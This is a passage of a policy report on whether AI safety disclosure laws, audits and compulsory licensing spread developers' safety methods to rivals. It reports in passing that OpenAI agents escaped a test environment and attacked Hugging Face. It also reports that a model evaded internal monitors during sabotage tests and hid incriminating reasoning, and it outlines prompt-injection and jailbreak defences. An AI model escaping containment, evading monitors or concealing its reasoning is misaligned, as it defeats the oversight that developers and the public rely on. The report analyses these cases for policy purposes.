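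| Needless refusals fell from 6% to 2% | Nothing, unless Firm A volunteers it | Nothing |
| The proportions, grading rules and training settings | Possibly, if officials request a detailed description | Nothing |
| The request pairs and the grading program | Nothing by default | Nothing |

The AI Office could end up understanding the recipe fairly well. A competitor would learn about as much as it does under SB 53.

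The figure for needless refusals is missing because the reporting duties concern systemic risk, which doesn't include failing to answer a biology student's question. The omission is a little odd, since the drafters clearly value methods like Firm A's. Samwald and colleagues count "targeted methods" that reduce a risk while preserving useful capabilities as advances in safety, such as reducing biological risks without unduly limiting beneficial biomedical uses. They add that such precision takes more effort and innovation.

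### Does "state of the art" include a rival's secrets?

The chapter doesn't commit signatories to share safety methods with one another. They do "recognise the advantages of collaborative efficiency", for example in sharing evaluation methods or infrastructure, and accept that cooperation may involve agreements to exchange information, but only in the recitals, which are introductory statements of principle rather than commitments. Any wider use of Firm A's recipe would therefore have to happen indirectly.

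The Code may encourage sharing by expecting companies to keep up with the best available methods. Under its recitals, signatories will often need "at least the state of the art" to manage a risk properly, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Samwald and colleagues define the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond "best practice", or what providers already accept as best.

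The commitments apply this expectation more strictly to tests than to safeguards. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods to evaluate a model and draw out its full capabilities. Safeguards need only be "appropriate", a term that covers best practice as well as the state of the art. A company that uses conventional refusal training could therefore argue that it complies, if the method suits the risk.

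The definition doesn't settle whether an unpublished method can be part of the state of the art. Suppose the model of a competitor, Firm B, still gives harmful answers to 8% of the requests in the same test. If Firm A has published its 1% result but not its method, the AI Office could reasonably ask Firm B why it is so far behind. Firm B would then have to develop its own method, buy a licence or hire people who know how to do it. If Firm A has published nothing, Firm B can't be expected to copy a method it has never heard of.

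So the expectation raises the standard without requiring anyone to share know-how. It may even give Firm A a reason to announce its result but keep its method secret, since the announcement would increase the pressure on its competitors without helping them much.

The Code's effect on published methods is more useful. A material improvement in evaluation methods can be grounds for updating a Model Report, so when one laboratory publishes a much better test for dangerous capabilities, others may have to revisit their own assessments. This gives a developer that wants the whole industry to use its test a good reason to publish it.

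### Guidance based on every company's reports

Unlike any single developer, the AI Office will see how each signatory protects its models and how well the protection works. If four of six companies described training on contrasting requests, and those four had better results, the Office could recommend the approach in general guidance without naming the companies. Companies that had never tried it would learn which kind of method to use and that it was probably worth the effort.

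The Code already provides some ways for such advice to have an effect. Signatories must take account of relevant information from the AI Office when they identify risks, and they are to interpret the chapter together with any guidance the Office issues. The Office also chairs a Signatory Taskforce, which is meant to promote coherent application of the Code, according to the European Commission. The Office could discuss common weaknesses with the Taskforce without circulating any signatory's report.

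The chapter's cybersecurity rules show how specific common standards can be. They include a registry of every device that stores unreleased model weights, encryption with at least 256-bit security, and a check at least every six months on which people and software have access to the weights. A signatory that departs from a listed measure must adopt an alternative that achieves the same objective. For safety methods, the chapter gives only examples, such as filtering training data or a model's outputs. Equally specific guidance on training recipes would probably help other developers more than the public summaries do.

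Confidentiality makes this hard to do for the methods that matter most. If only Firm A uses contrasting pairs, guidance that describes the technique reveals the firm's secret even if it leaves out the firm's name. The Office would therefore have to be vaguer about a method that only one company has discovered. It can safely recommend a method that several companies already use, but such a method has probably begun to spread anyway through papers and departing staff. The plans in Model Reports are even more sensitive, because passing product plans between rivals could raise problems under Article 101 of the EU treaty, which restricts agreements between competitors.

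The chapter does not require the Office to write such guidance. If the Office did write it, the guidance would spread general lessons and raise the standard, but Firm A would have no duty to help anyone apply those lessons. I still expect this to be the most productive indirect route, because it depends on officials using information they already have.

### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

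A signatory can avoid some of the work if its new model is no riskier than a "safe reference model". The reference model must either predate the chapter's publication or have gone through a full risk assessment, with its Model Report already at the AI Office. There must also be no reasonable grounds to think its systemic risks unacceptable. For each risk, the new model must meet three conditions:

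1. It creates no materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. It scores no higher on relevant capability benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor increases that don't materially add to the risk.
3. It has no known difference, including in its safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially.

A model that qualifies for a given risk doesn't need independent external evaluation for that risk, and the company doesn't have to publish a summary of its Model Report. If the model qualifies for every risk, it is also exempt from the report updates required every six months for a company's most capable models.

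The reference model may belong to another company, so knowing about a rival's safeguards has some commercial value. Firm B could save time and money by showing that its new model is as safe as Firm A's, but it would need "sufficient visibility" into Firm A's architecture, capabilities and safety mitigations. Under the chapter, a company is presumed to have this visibility if it has all the information needed for a full risk assessment, including the reference model's weights.

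Firm A is very unlikely to give a competitor its weights just to reduce the competitor's paperwork. The provision is much more practical when the reference is one of the company's own earlier models, or a model with public weights that its developer has documented well. It also can't be used at the frontier, because a model that is materially more capable than its reference fails the benchmark condition.

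This provision therefore gives companies a small incentive to seek other companies' know-how, but it doesn't require anyone to share it. It also doesn't raise the standard, because the new model only has to match the old one. Its clearest effect on disclosure is to reduce it, since companies don't have to publish a summary for qualifying models.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

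The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which must be wrong because news of the requests was out by the 26th. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk.

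A Commission spokesman told Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. That figure overstates the scrutiny of safety methods, since Mondaq links it to questions about copyright and training data. The Commission hasn't said how many companies had to answer questions about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

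Virkkunen described the safety questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked companies how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they monitor models after release, and how they take account of outside safety recommendations. Some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months.

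The question about outside recommendations is the most relevant to how safety methods spread. A company that has to explain why it ignored good advice may adopt a published technique sooner. But the question covers companies' use of what they already know rather than their sharing of it, and their answers go to the Commission.

The Commission's power to request information could reveal more of Firm A's recipe than the Model Report does. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can require documents and any additional information necessary to show compliance, as Mondaq explains. If Firm A claimed that its weapons safeguards were adequate and officials doubted its tests, they could ask for the grading rules. They would find it harder to justify requesting the recipe out of interest alone. Before making a formal request, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, according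 to the European Commission's *Article 91*. That dialogue might settle how much detail the office needs.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million in California. The threat of fines should push companies to give the AI Office better information and protect their models more carefully. If the Office found Firm B's safeguards inadequate, it could order improvements or restrict the model's sale in the EU, but it appears to have no power to make Firm A share its safety methods with Firm B.

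## What the published documents reveal about methods

In their recent system cards, developers usually name a safeguard and report how well it performed, but they rarely explain it in enough detail for another company to copy it. That is disclosure level 2 or the lower end of level 3. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed this much before SB 53 took effect, so the law can't explain much of this disclosure.

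### Safeguards in three companies' documents

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains the company's defence against prompt injection fairly well. OpenAI trained the model against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that tries to slip malicious instructions past it. On internal tests with instructions hidden in outside material, the defence's success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell to about one-eighteenth of their earlier level. A rival learns the general approach and how well it can work, but not how many attacks OpenAI used or how it kept the model from ignoring legitimate instructions too.

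OpenAI is vaguer about jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules. It credits the improvement to "new robustness safety training techniques". It gives more detail about the test, in which half the prompts came from an attacker that was not used to generate the training data. To detect misbehaviour by the model itself, OpenAI monitors every session in which Astra uses tools, including the model's written reasoning. When the internal version of this monitoring system finds a problem, it alerts staff who can stop the work.

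Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers, separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards because anyone can use it. In the card for both models, Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5 when the classifiers do not trigger, and about as well as an older model, Opus 4.8, when they do. This gives readers a rough idea of how much the classifiers reduce performance.

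The security vendor NeuralTrust says Claude Opus 5 has a two-stage filter against cyberattacks. As described, the filter resembles Anthropic's published Constitutional Classifiers++. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model assesses its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends, but the executive summary gives only the conclusion.

The evidence on Google is older. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found that Google listed the safeguards it had added to Gemini 2.5 but gave no results showing how well they worked. They also quote Google's description of how it releases models in stages.

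The levels below are this report's interpretation of the wording, not ratings from the companies or a regulator. Each applies only to the passage described, and a long card may contain more detail elsewhere.

| Developer and safeguard | Telling phrase | Level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Astra: prompt injection | "adversarial training with an automated red-teaming agent" | 3, lower end |
| OpenAI, Astra: jailbreaks | "new robustness safety training techniques" | 2, with test results |
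| OpenAI, Astra: monitoring | "universal monitoring of full trajectories including chains of thought" | 2 |
| Anthropic, Fable 5: misuse | "additional safeguards to prevent misuse for cybersecurity" | 2 |
| Anthropic, Opus 5: cyber filter | "a probe screens internal activations across all traffic" (NeuralTrust's words) | 2 to 3 |
| Anthropic, Opus 5: alignment | "shows no new concerning alignment properties" | 1 |
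| Google, Gemini 2.5: added safeguards | A list without results | 2 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5: staged release | "constantly testing to ensure mitigations are working as intended" | 1 |

None of these passages reaches level 4. Firm A could describe its recipe in the style of any of them without disclosing the proportions or grading rules.

### Papers that no law required

The same companies have published much more in technical papers. OpenAI's disclosure of its method for ranking instructions by source reached level 5, but its Astra card reports a score of 99.99% on tests of the same ability and only outlines the training. Besides naming the two stages, Anthropic's paper on Constitutional Classifiers++ reports how much computation the filter requires and how it held up under attack.

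An engineer at another company should start with the papers. But a developer chooses which methods to write up, so its papers probably make it look more open about its methods than it generally is. System cards accompany each major release and cover safeguards that may never appear in a paper.

A card can also make a paper more useful by showing competitors that the paper's method went from research into a product, which a paper alone usually can't establish. In the Astra card, OpenAI cites its GPT-Red work and explains that it scaled the approach up for this model.

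Other public documents are less useful to engineers. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) condenses its technical assessments into "accessible highlights" for general readers. OpenAI's announcement before Astra's release was at level 1 or 2. In it, the company said it had trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and had added protections against misuse, and promised more detail in the system card.

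### How often companies disclose what works

Wan and colleagues provide a useful baseline, because they assessed models that companies had chosen as their flagships in May 2025, before California or the EU had finished writing its rules. They scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of transparency. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time, and the companies could then contest the results. Five of the indicators concern safeguards:

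| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Which safeguards it added after the model's initial training | 8 |
| Which risk each safeguard addresses | 5 |
| How it protects the model from theft | 8 |
| Test results showing how well the safeguards work | 3 |
| The code and prompts needed to repeat those tests | 0 |

Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published test results. Meta and xAI scored zero on all five indicators. Even a company that met the last indicator would have revealed how to test its safeguards but not how to build them.

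The average overall score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Changes in method may explain some of the drop, since the researchers rewrote many indicators and only seven companies prepared their own reports, down from 14. Signatories of the EU Code scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies. Companies choose whether to sign, so the difference doesn't show that the Code made any of them more open.

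### Frameworks that became less specific

The closest thing to a study of compliance with SB 53 is *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026). Zhu traced 710 commitments through successive versions of seven companies' safety frameworks, comparing 12 pairs of versions in all. For each material change, Zhu asked whether a reader of the company's own account of the revision would learn what had changed and in which direction.

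The companies had published an account for eight of the 12 pairs. In those eight, 252 of 392 material changes (64%) failed the test. The company had named only the general subject of 134 of these changes and had not mentioned the other 118 at all. About 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document.

Several of the changes replaced a specific commitment with a looser one:

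| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, on AI speeding up AI research | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| xAI, on when a model is safe to deploy | "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" (a test of honesty) | Criteria "incorporating a margin of security" |
| Anthropic, on security audits | "independent testing with expert red-teamers", among other checks | Controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed" |
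| Microsoft, on reviewing its framework | "Every six months" | "At least every twelve months" |

These examples give some support to the worry that SB 53 rewards vagueness. xAI removed its number in June 2026, six months after the law took effect. But Google DeepMind removed its own on 22 September 2025, a week before Governor Newsom signed the bill. Companies evidently have other reasons to prefer loose wording, such as doubt about whether the original number made sense.

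Zhu also found that companies were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. Weakenings failed the test 70% of the time and strengthenings 52%. Companies left out weakenings entirely only slightly more often than strengthenings (33% against 30%), so most of the gap came from vaguer descriptions of weakenings.

Awkwardly, Anthropic's Claude models did the study's first round of coding and all the reliability checks. Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, but no second person coded the documents independently. The models agreed well on whether a commitment had changed and less well on whether the company had announced it. The quoted wording is stronger evidence than the percentages, because anyone can compare the two versions.

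### Alleged breaches of SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The group claimed that OpenAI had skipped extra safeguards required by its own framework (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI seems to have argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the model lacked the autonomy that would have triggered those safeguards. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker model already led the world on tests of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and wrote on X that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Fortune, 2026).

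The Attorney General's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. In his summary, a company adopts a safety plan of its choice, changes it when it likes, and must not violate or lie about it. This is harsh but fair as far as safety methods are concerned. Even if the Midas Project is right, the remedy would be for OpenAI to follow its plan, and competitors would learn nothing new about how the safeguards work.

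xAI's framework may raise a simpler question. Zhu found no account of any kind for any of its four revisions, including the one in June 2026, which made 44 material changes. If xAI is above the revenue threshold and has not published the justification that SB 53 requires somewhere else, the Attorney General has good reason to ask for it.

California's most visible action so far concerns an incident rather than a framework. OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September as part of a formal investigation, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). His statement refers to developers' "moral and legal responsibility" to prevent cyberattacks and to the industry's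 compliance with California laws, but it does not mention SB 53. TheWrap's *Rob Bonta* reports that he also said his office was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that OpenAI declined to comment.

A subpoena can obtain much more detail than a published framework contains, possibly including the unredacted text that SB 53 requires companies to keep. Bonta's office is also building expertise through an AI oversight programme, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. But investigators collect technical detail to decide whether a company broke the law, and have no reason to pass it on to competitors.

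The size of the penalties also matters. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, a 2026 paper on laws that make developers describe their training data, warns that a company may rationally break such a law if complying would expose it to copyright or privacy claims larger than the penalty. The paper doesn't discuss safety methods, but the same calculation would apply to any future law that required companies to disclose a valuable method and capped the fine at $1 million.

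### Did the laws change anything?

With SB 53, California mostly codified the safety disclosures that leading companies already made. In the bill's findings, reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of safety rules and real cases, legislators wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the publication of frameworks as best practice, but that some companies' reports were inconsistent or insufficient.

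The Astra card contains a good deal that SB 53 doesn't require. OpenAI reports that the model refuses fewer harmless requests, resists prompt injection better and applies stricter limits for teenagers. These are selling points, so OpenAI would presumably have published them even without a law.

The laws had a clearer effect on the paperwork. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework two weeks before SB 53 took effect, and Zhu notes that its clause on updates follows the statute almost word for word. Two days before the law took effect, xAI renamed its risk management policy a frontier AI framework, the statute's own term. Microsoft said it had changed how often it reviews its framework "to align with regulatory obligations". Those obligations require only one review a year, so in this small respect the legal minimum led Microsoft to review its framework less often than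 before.

SB 53 probably matters more for companies that disclosed little before it, such as Meta and xAI. The transparency index can't show whether they have improved, because its latest scores predate the law.

Comparing disclosures before and after SB 53 also cannot show what the law achieved. Companies failed to properly explain 60% of changes in the three pairs of versions completed before 2026 and 67% in the five completed afterwards. But the two groups involve different companies and revisions, and the EU Code arrived at nearly the same time as SB 53. Models also became more dangerous, which gives companies more to report and more to hide. If voluntary disclosure was already declining, a law that held it steady would appear to have had no effect.

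A comparison group would help, but it is hard to find when every large developer becomes subject to the law on the same day. Smaller developers are a poor substitute because they have different customers and risks. Comparing safeguards within the same system cards might work better. SB 53 covers protections against biological weapons but not needless refusals, so a researcher could check whether detail about those protections grew faster than detail about refusals after January 2026. Neither Zhu nor Wan and colleagues made that comparison.

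### Can a vague description still help a rival?

A competitor gains something just from learning that a method works, because many research ideas fail and managers have to decide which to fund. If Firm B reads that training against an automated attacker cut a leading model's failures by a factor of 18, it can put ten engineers on the same idea with much less fear of wasting their time. Its staff can also cite the result when they ask for computing power.

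Customers can also press companies to disclose more. Wan and colleagues found that the four companies selling mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high, on average, as the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. They suggest that a business wants more information because it takes on some of the model's risks. The sample is small, though, and Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39. Investors could also press for disclosure, but none of these studies measures whether they do.

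Outside pressure can get companies to disclose more. When the index's researchers asked companies for reports in 2024, the companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. But the pressure seems to have less effect once a company is no longer near the bottom of the ranking. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle in 2025, and Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies try to avoid a bad score but see little reward for a very good one.

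A published claim also gives outsiders something to hold the company to. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a 2026 paper on models that companies use only in-house, argues that SB 53's frameworks create a written record that regulators and others can use if a company's claims prove misleading. The Midas Project's complaint relied on such a record. The paper concedes that a developer could still understate its risks if nobody outside can check them.

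These benefits are real, but they depend on outsiders being able to interpret the results, and system cards make that difficult. OpenAI warns that readers generally shouldn't compare scores even between its own cards, because its tests and grading rules change. Its jailbreak test used prompts designed to defeat its earlier models, so those models were bound to compare poorly with Astra. A customer choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic can't learn much from their scores, because each company runs different private tests.

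Vague descriptions also help the strongest competitors most. A laboratory with hundreds of safety researchers may need only a hint and a target to work out a method, while a smaller developer with the same information still has to run all the experiments.

Warnings are a partial exception, because a company can act on one without knowing much about how another company found the problem. OpenAI disclosed that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instruct it to carry out sabotage, and that the model is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. Any developer that relies on reading a model's reasoning can respond by testing its own monitors and adding other checks, without OpenAI's code.

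## Outside audits, compulsory licensing and the legal limits on forced disclosure

Under the disclosure laws, Firm A's safety method stays inside the company or, at most, goes into a confidential file at the AI Office. Several newer American measures would let private outsiders see what companies redact. Legislators could go further and order a company to license or publish its method, but then they would have to deal with patent law and the Constitution.

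### Illinois's compulsory audits

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the act, SB 315, in July 2026. From 1 January 2028, each developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the act. The act otherwise resembles California's and New York's laws.

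The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) lets the auditor see everything "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. It also lets the developer restrict note-taking and copying, require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, and impose confidentiality. Latham & Watkins describes the same terms in the signed act.

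How much of the recipe an auditor needs depends on what Firm A promised. If its framework mentions safety training, the auditor needs evidence that the training took place and perhaps the test results, which is disclosure level 3. The auditor needs the proportions and grading rules only if Firm A made a commitment about them, because the auditor checks whether the company kept its commitments, not whether it uses the best available method.

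The auditor's report can recommend better ways to comply, but those recommendations are for Firm A. Within 30 days, Firm A must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and it also sends the redacted copy to the state. Any of the auditor's working papers that reach the state are exempt from its public records law.

Auditors could still apply some general lessons from one company to another. Latham & Watkins expect few candidates to have both the technical expertise and the independence that the act demands, so the same firms may well audit several rivals, which the amendment doesn't forbid. An auditor who has seen safety training at four companies will recognise careless work at a fifth, and could tell Firm B to test for needless refusals without mentioning Firm A. Confidentiality terms would stop auditors from sharing a company's specific methods, but auditors would keep the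 judgement they gained from earlier audits.

### California's voluntary verifiers

California took a softer approach. On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a state designation for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors.

SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire a verification organisation. By 1 January 2028, the state must publish its criteria for designating these organisations, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to a standard identified under the act counts as relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. That gives companies a modest reason to volunteer for an audit. The act gives the verifier no right to see anything, so its contract with the developer determines what it can see and what it must keep confidential.

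Designated organisations must send the state an annual report summarising their standards and methods, with trade secrets redacted. These methods are for checking a model rather than making it safer, but test procedures are also safety methods. A smaller developer could learn from a good summary of how professionals test for weapons risks.

SB 813 also requires the state to convene working groups that include "engineers from AI companies that are competitors" as well as safety experts, and to report the groups' findings to the legislature. The groups will discuss standards and criteria for verifiers. Engineers don't have to reveal their companies' methods, but one who argues that a test is too easy will have to explain why, and the others will learn something from the explanation.

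From 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law to register. The auditor must give the audited company a report identifying deficiencies and, where appropriate, ways to fix them, and must keep the supporting documents for ten years. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version allowed auditors to disclose a client's confidential information only with written authorisation or in listed cases such as a subpoena or an official inquiry. The summary of auditors' duties in the later text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), omits that rule. The change probably won't release many secrets, because accountants have their own professional code, and contracts and trade secret law bind other auditors.

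Auditors who change jobs may carry more knowledge between companies than audit reports do. AB 1405 bars auditors from seeking a job with the audited company during the audit, but not with its competitors, so someone who audited Firm A could join Firm B a month later. Using Firm A's confidential method there would still be misappropriation, though it would be hard to prove that a general idea came from one particular document.

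### The FRONTIER Act

The most intrusive American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would create two levels of outside review. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI and taken in more than $50 million over three years would need annual compliance audits much like those in Illinois. Those that have spent at least $10 billion and taken in more than $5 billion would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

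A licensed verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, meaning that the expected benefits of its models outweigh the catastrophic risk, so it would have good reason to study how a safeguard works. The bill would give the verifier prompt access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and a developer that refused could owe up to $1 million a day. Confidentiality terms would have to be "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. If Firm A's weapons safeguards depended on the recipe, a verifier could plausibly demand the proportions and grading rules (level 4).

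The verifier would report to the company and the Commerce Department at least every six months. It would recommend corrections. The company would have 14 days to explain its response, and the verifier would then have a week to say whether that response was good enough. This is a much better way to give companies practical advice than a published framework. Suppose the same verifier assessed Firm A, whose model gives harmful answers to 1% of test requests, and Firm B, whose model does so for 8%. The verifier would know that Firm B could do better and roughly what kind of training might help.

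The verifier would also have a reason to push Firm B, because the department could revoke its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately safe, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. But the bill doesn't give the verifier permission to pass on one client's secrets in its advice to another. As with guidance from the AI Office, even a hint could reveal a method that only one company uses.

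The public version of the verifier's report would help Firm B less. Companies could redact trade secrets, as they can under SB 53, and also their "risk-prevention mechanisms". A safety method is more or less by definition a risk-prevention mechanism, so Firm A could redact its recipe without showing that it had any commercial value. Officials could challenge an excessive redaction and have the department review it within 30 days, but they would have trouble arguing that a training recipe for preventing weapons misuse fell outside the exemption. The department's annual report to Congress would have to leave out the same material.

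Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, considers the bill the most promising proposal so far because licensed verifiers can update their methods as technology changes, while a statute is hard to update. That is a good argument for having verifiers judge safety. Whether the system also spreads safety methods would depend on the department turning what verifiers learn into minimum requirements for everyone's frameworks, which it would have to review every year.

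The bill has not passed. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte told Saxena (2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*) that he hoped for a hearing in November. By 1 December, Trahan was reportedly rewriting it and might proceed without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her version would override only weaker state laws and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any version not enacted by then will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, which probably helps Trahan's version more than the original.

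### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, voluntarily committed the company to hosting embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also called for slower AI development in the essay, and Altman agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*.

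An embedded evaluator works alongside the company's staff and could see a method while engineers are still developing it, including the versions that failed. Failed versions rarely appear in audit files, and they are often what competitors most want to know about. But an invited evaluator has no statutory right to any document, and the company can restrict or end the arrangement.

The contracts will therefore matter more than the pledges. If Anthropic and OpenAI want lessons to spread, they could let evaluators publish general findings after a fixed delay, and let one organisation work at both companies and compare them. If a contract treats everything an evaluator sees as confidential, the evaluation can at best make that company's own models safer. Neither pledge requires the companies to allow such publication or comparison.

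### What a compulsory patent licence would give a rival

Legislators who want a method to reach competitors could require its owner to license it. American law already contains such a rule for pollution control. Section 308 of the Clean Air Act, which Congress added in 1970, allows a court to order the owner of a patent to license it to a company that needs it to meet certain emission limits. Four conditions apply:

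1. The patented technology is in public or commercial use, or intended for it, and the company can't reasonably obtain it otherwise.
2. The company needs it to comply with the Act's rules for new industrial plants, hazardous air pollutants or new motor vehicles.
3. No reasonable alternative would achieve the same result.
4. Without a licence, competition may fall substantially or a monopoly may tend to form.

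The company can petition the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whose rules expect it to have first tried to get a licence from the owner. The EPA may then apply to the Attorney General, who decides whether the conditions are met and may certify the case to a federal district court. After a hearing, the court may order a licence on reasonable terms, which would normally include payment. The EPA, the Attorney General and the court can each stop the process.

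No court appears to have ordered a licence under section 308 in more than fifty years. The section may still be useful, since a patent owner who knows about it may settle on a reasonable price. But its conditions are hard to satisfy, particularly the third. Emission rules usually set a limit and let companies choose how to meet it, so there is often a way to comply without the patent.

An AI version would first need something like an emission limit, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers. Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code sets one, so Firm B could hardly show that it needed Firm A's method to comply. If a law set a limit of 2%, Firm B, at 8%, would have a much better case. Firm A would reply that Firm B could use a stricter filter instead, and the court would have to decide whether the extra refusals made that alternative unreasonable.

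A more basic problem is that a patent licence only stops Firm A from suing Firm B for using the patented invention. It doesn't make Firm A explain anything. If Firm A has kept its method as a trade secret, there is no patent to license. Companies have good reason to keep training methods secret, because a patent would publish the idea and they would struggle to detect a rival using it internally.

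Even a patented recipe could leave out much of what a competitor needs. A patent must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it, but it needn't include what the owner learns after filing. Firm A could patent the general method of training on contrasting requests, then spend a year finding the best proportions and keep them secret.

Vaccine makers met this problem during the pandemic. In October 2020, Moderna promised not to enforce its Covid-19 patents while the pandemic lasted. But Afrigen, a South African company working with the World Health Organization, still lacked Moderna's know-how. It had to recreate the vaccine from public information without Moderna's help, and it produced its first laboratory batches only in early 2022.

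A law could make Firm A share its know-how only by ordering it to hand over documents and perhaps lend its engineers to competitors. Such an order would take something the law treats as the company's property.

### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and the Supreme Court applied this to trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). The case concerned the safety data that pesticide makers had to give the EPA before selling a product. Monsanto, which had spent more than $23.6 million on its data, objected to a law that let the agency use the data when assessing competitors' products and disclose some of it to the public.

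The Court held that the data were property to the extent that state law protected them as trade secrets. Disclosure could destroy that property, because a secret's value depends on others not having it. Whether disclosure was a taking depended largely on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978 the statute guaranteed that trade secrets would be kept confidential, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. The Court found no taking of data submitted before 1972, when the statute gave no such guarantee, or after Congress changed the law in 1978, when companies knew the conditions and chose to submit their data in return for permission to sell pesticides.

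Monsanto could claim compensation, but it couldn't stop a taking for a public purpose just because the government hadn't paid in advance. Forced disclosure that takes a trade secret can therefore be lawful if the government is willing to pay.

*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) makes the state's position look weaker. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand in order of quantity, and allowed the state to publish the lists if doing so could reduce risks to public health. The federal appeals court in Boston upheld an order blocking the law. The judges in the majority didn't agree on all the reasoning. The lead opinion stressed the value of the recipes, the companies' long efforts to keep them secret and the weak evidence that publishing whole ingredient lists would improve health. It also rejected the argument that the companies had given up their secrets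 by choosing to sell in Massachusetts.

The main legal question is therefore what a state may demand in exchange for access to its market. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court let the government require disclosure in exchange for permission to sell pesticides, which are dangerous and couldn't be sold without federal approval. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it refused to extend that reasoning to raisins, because selling an ordinary product isn't a special benefit from the government. Frontier models fall somewhere between the two. Like pesticides, they can pose severe risks, but no American law requires approval before their release. A federal licensing system for AI would make a disclosure condition easier to defend.

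### xAI and compelled speech

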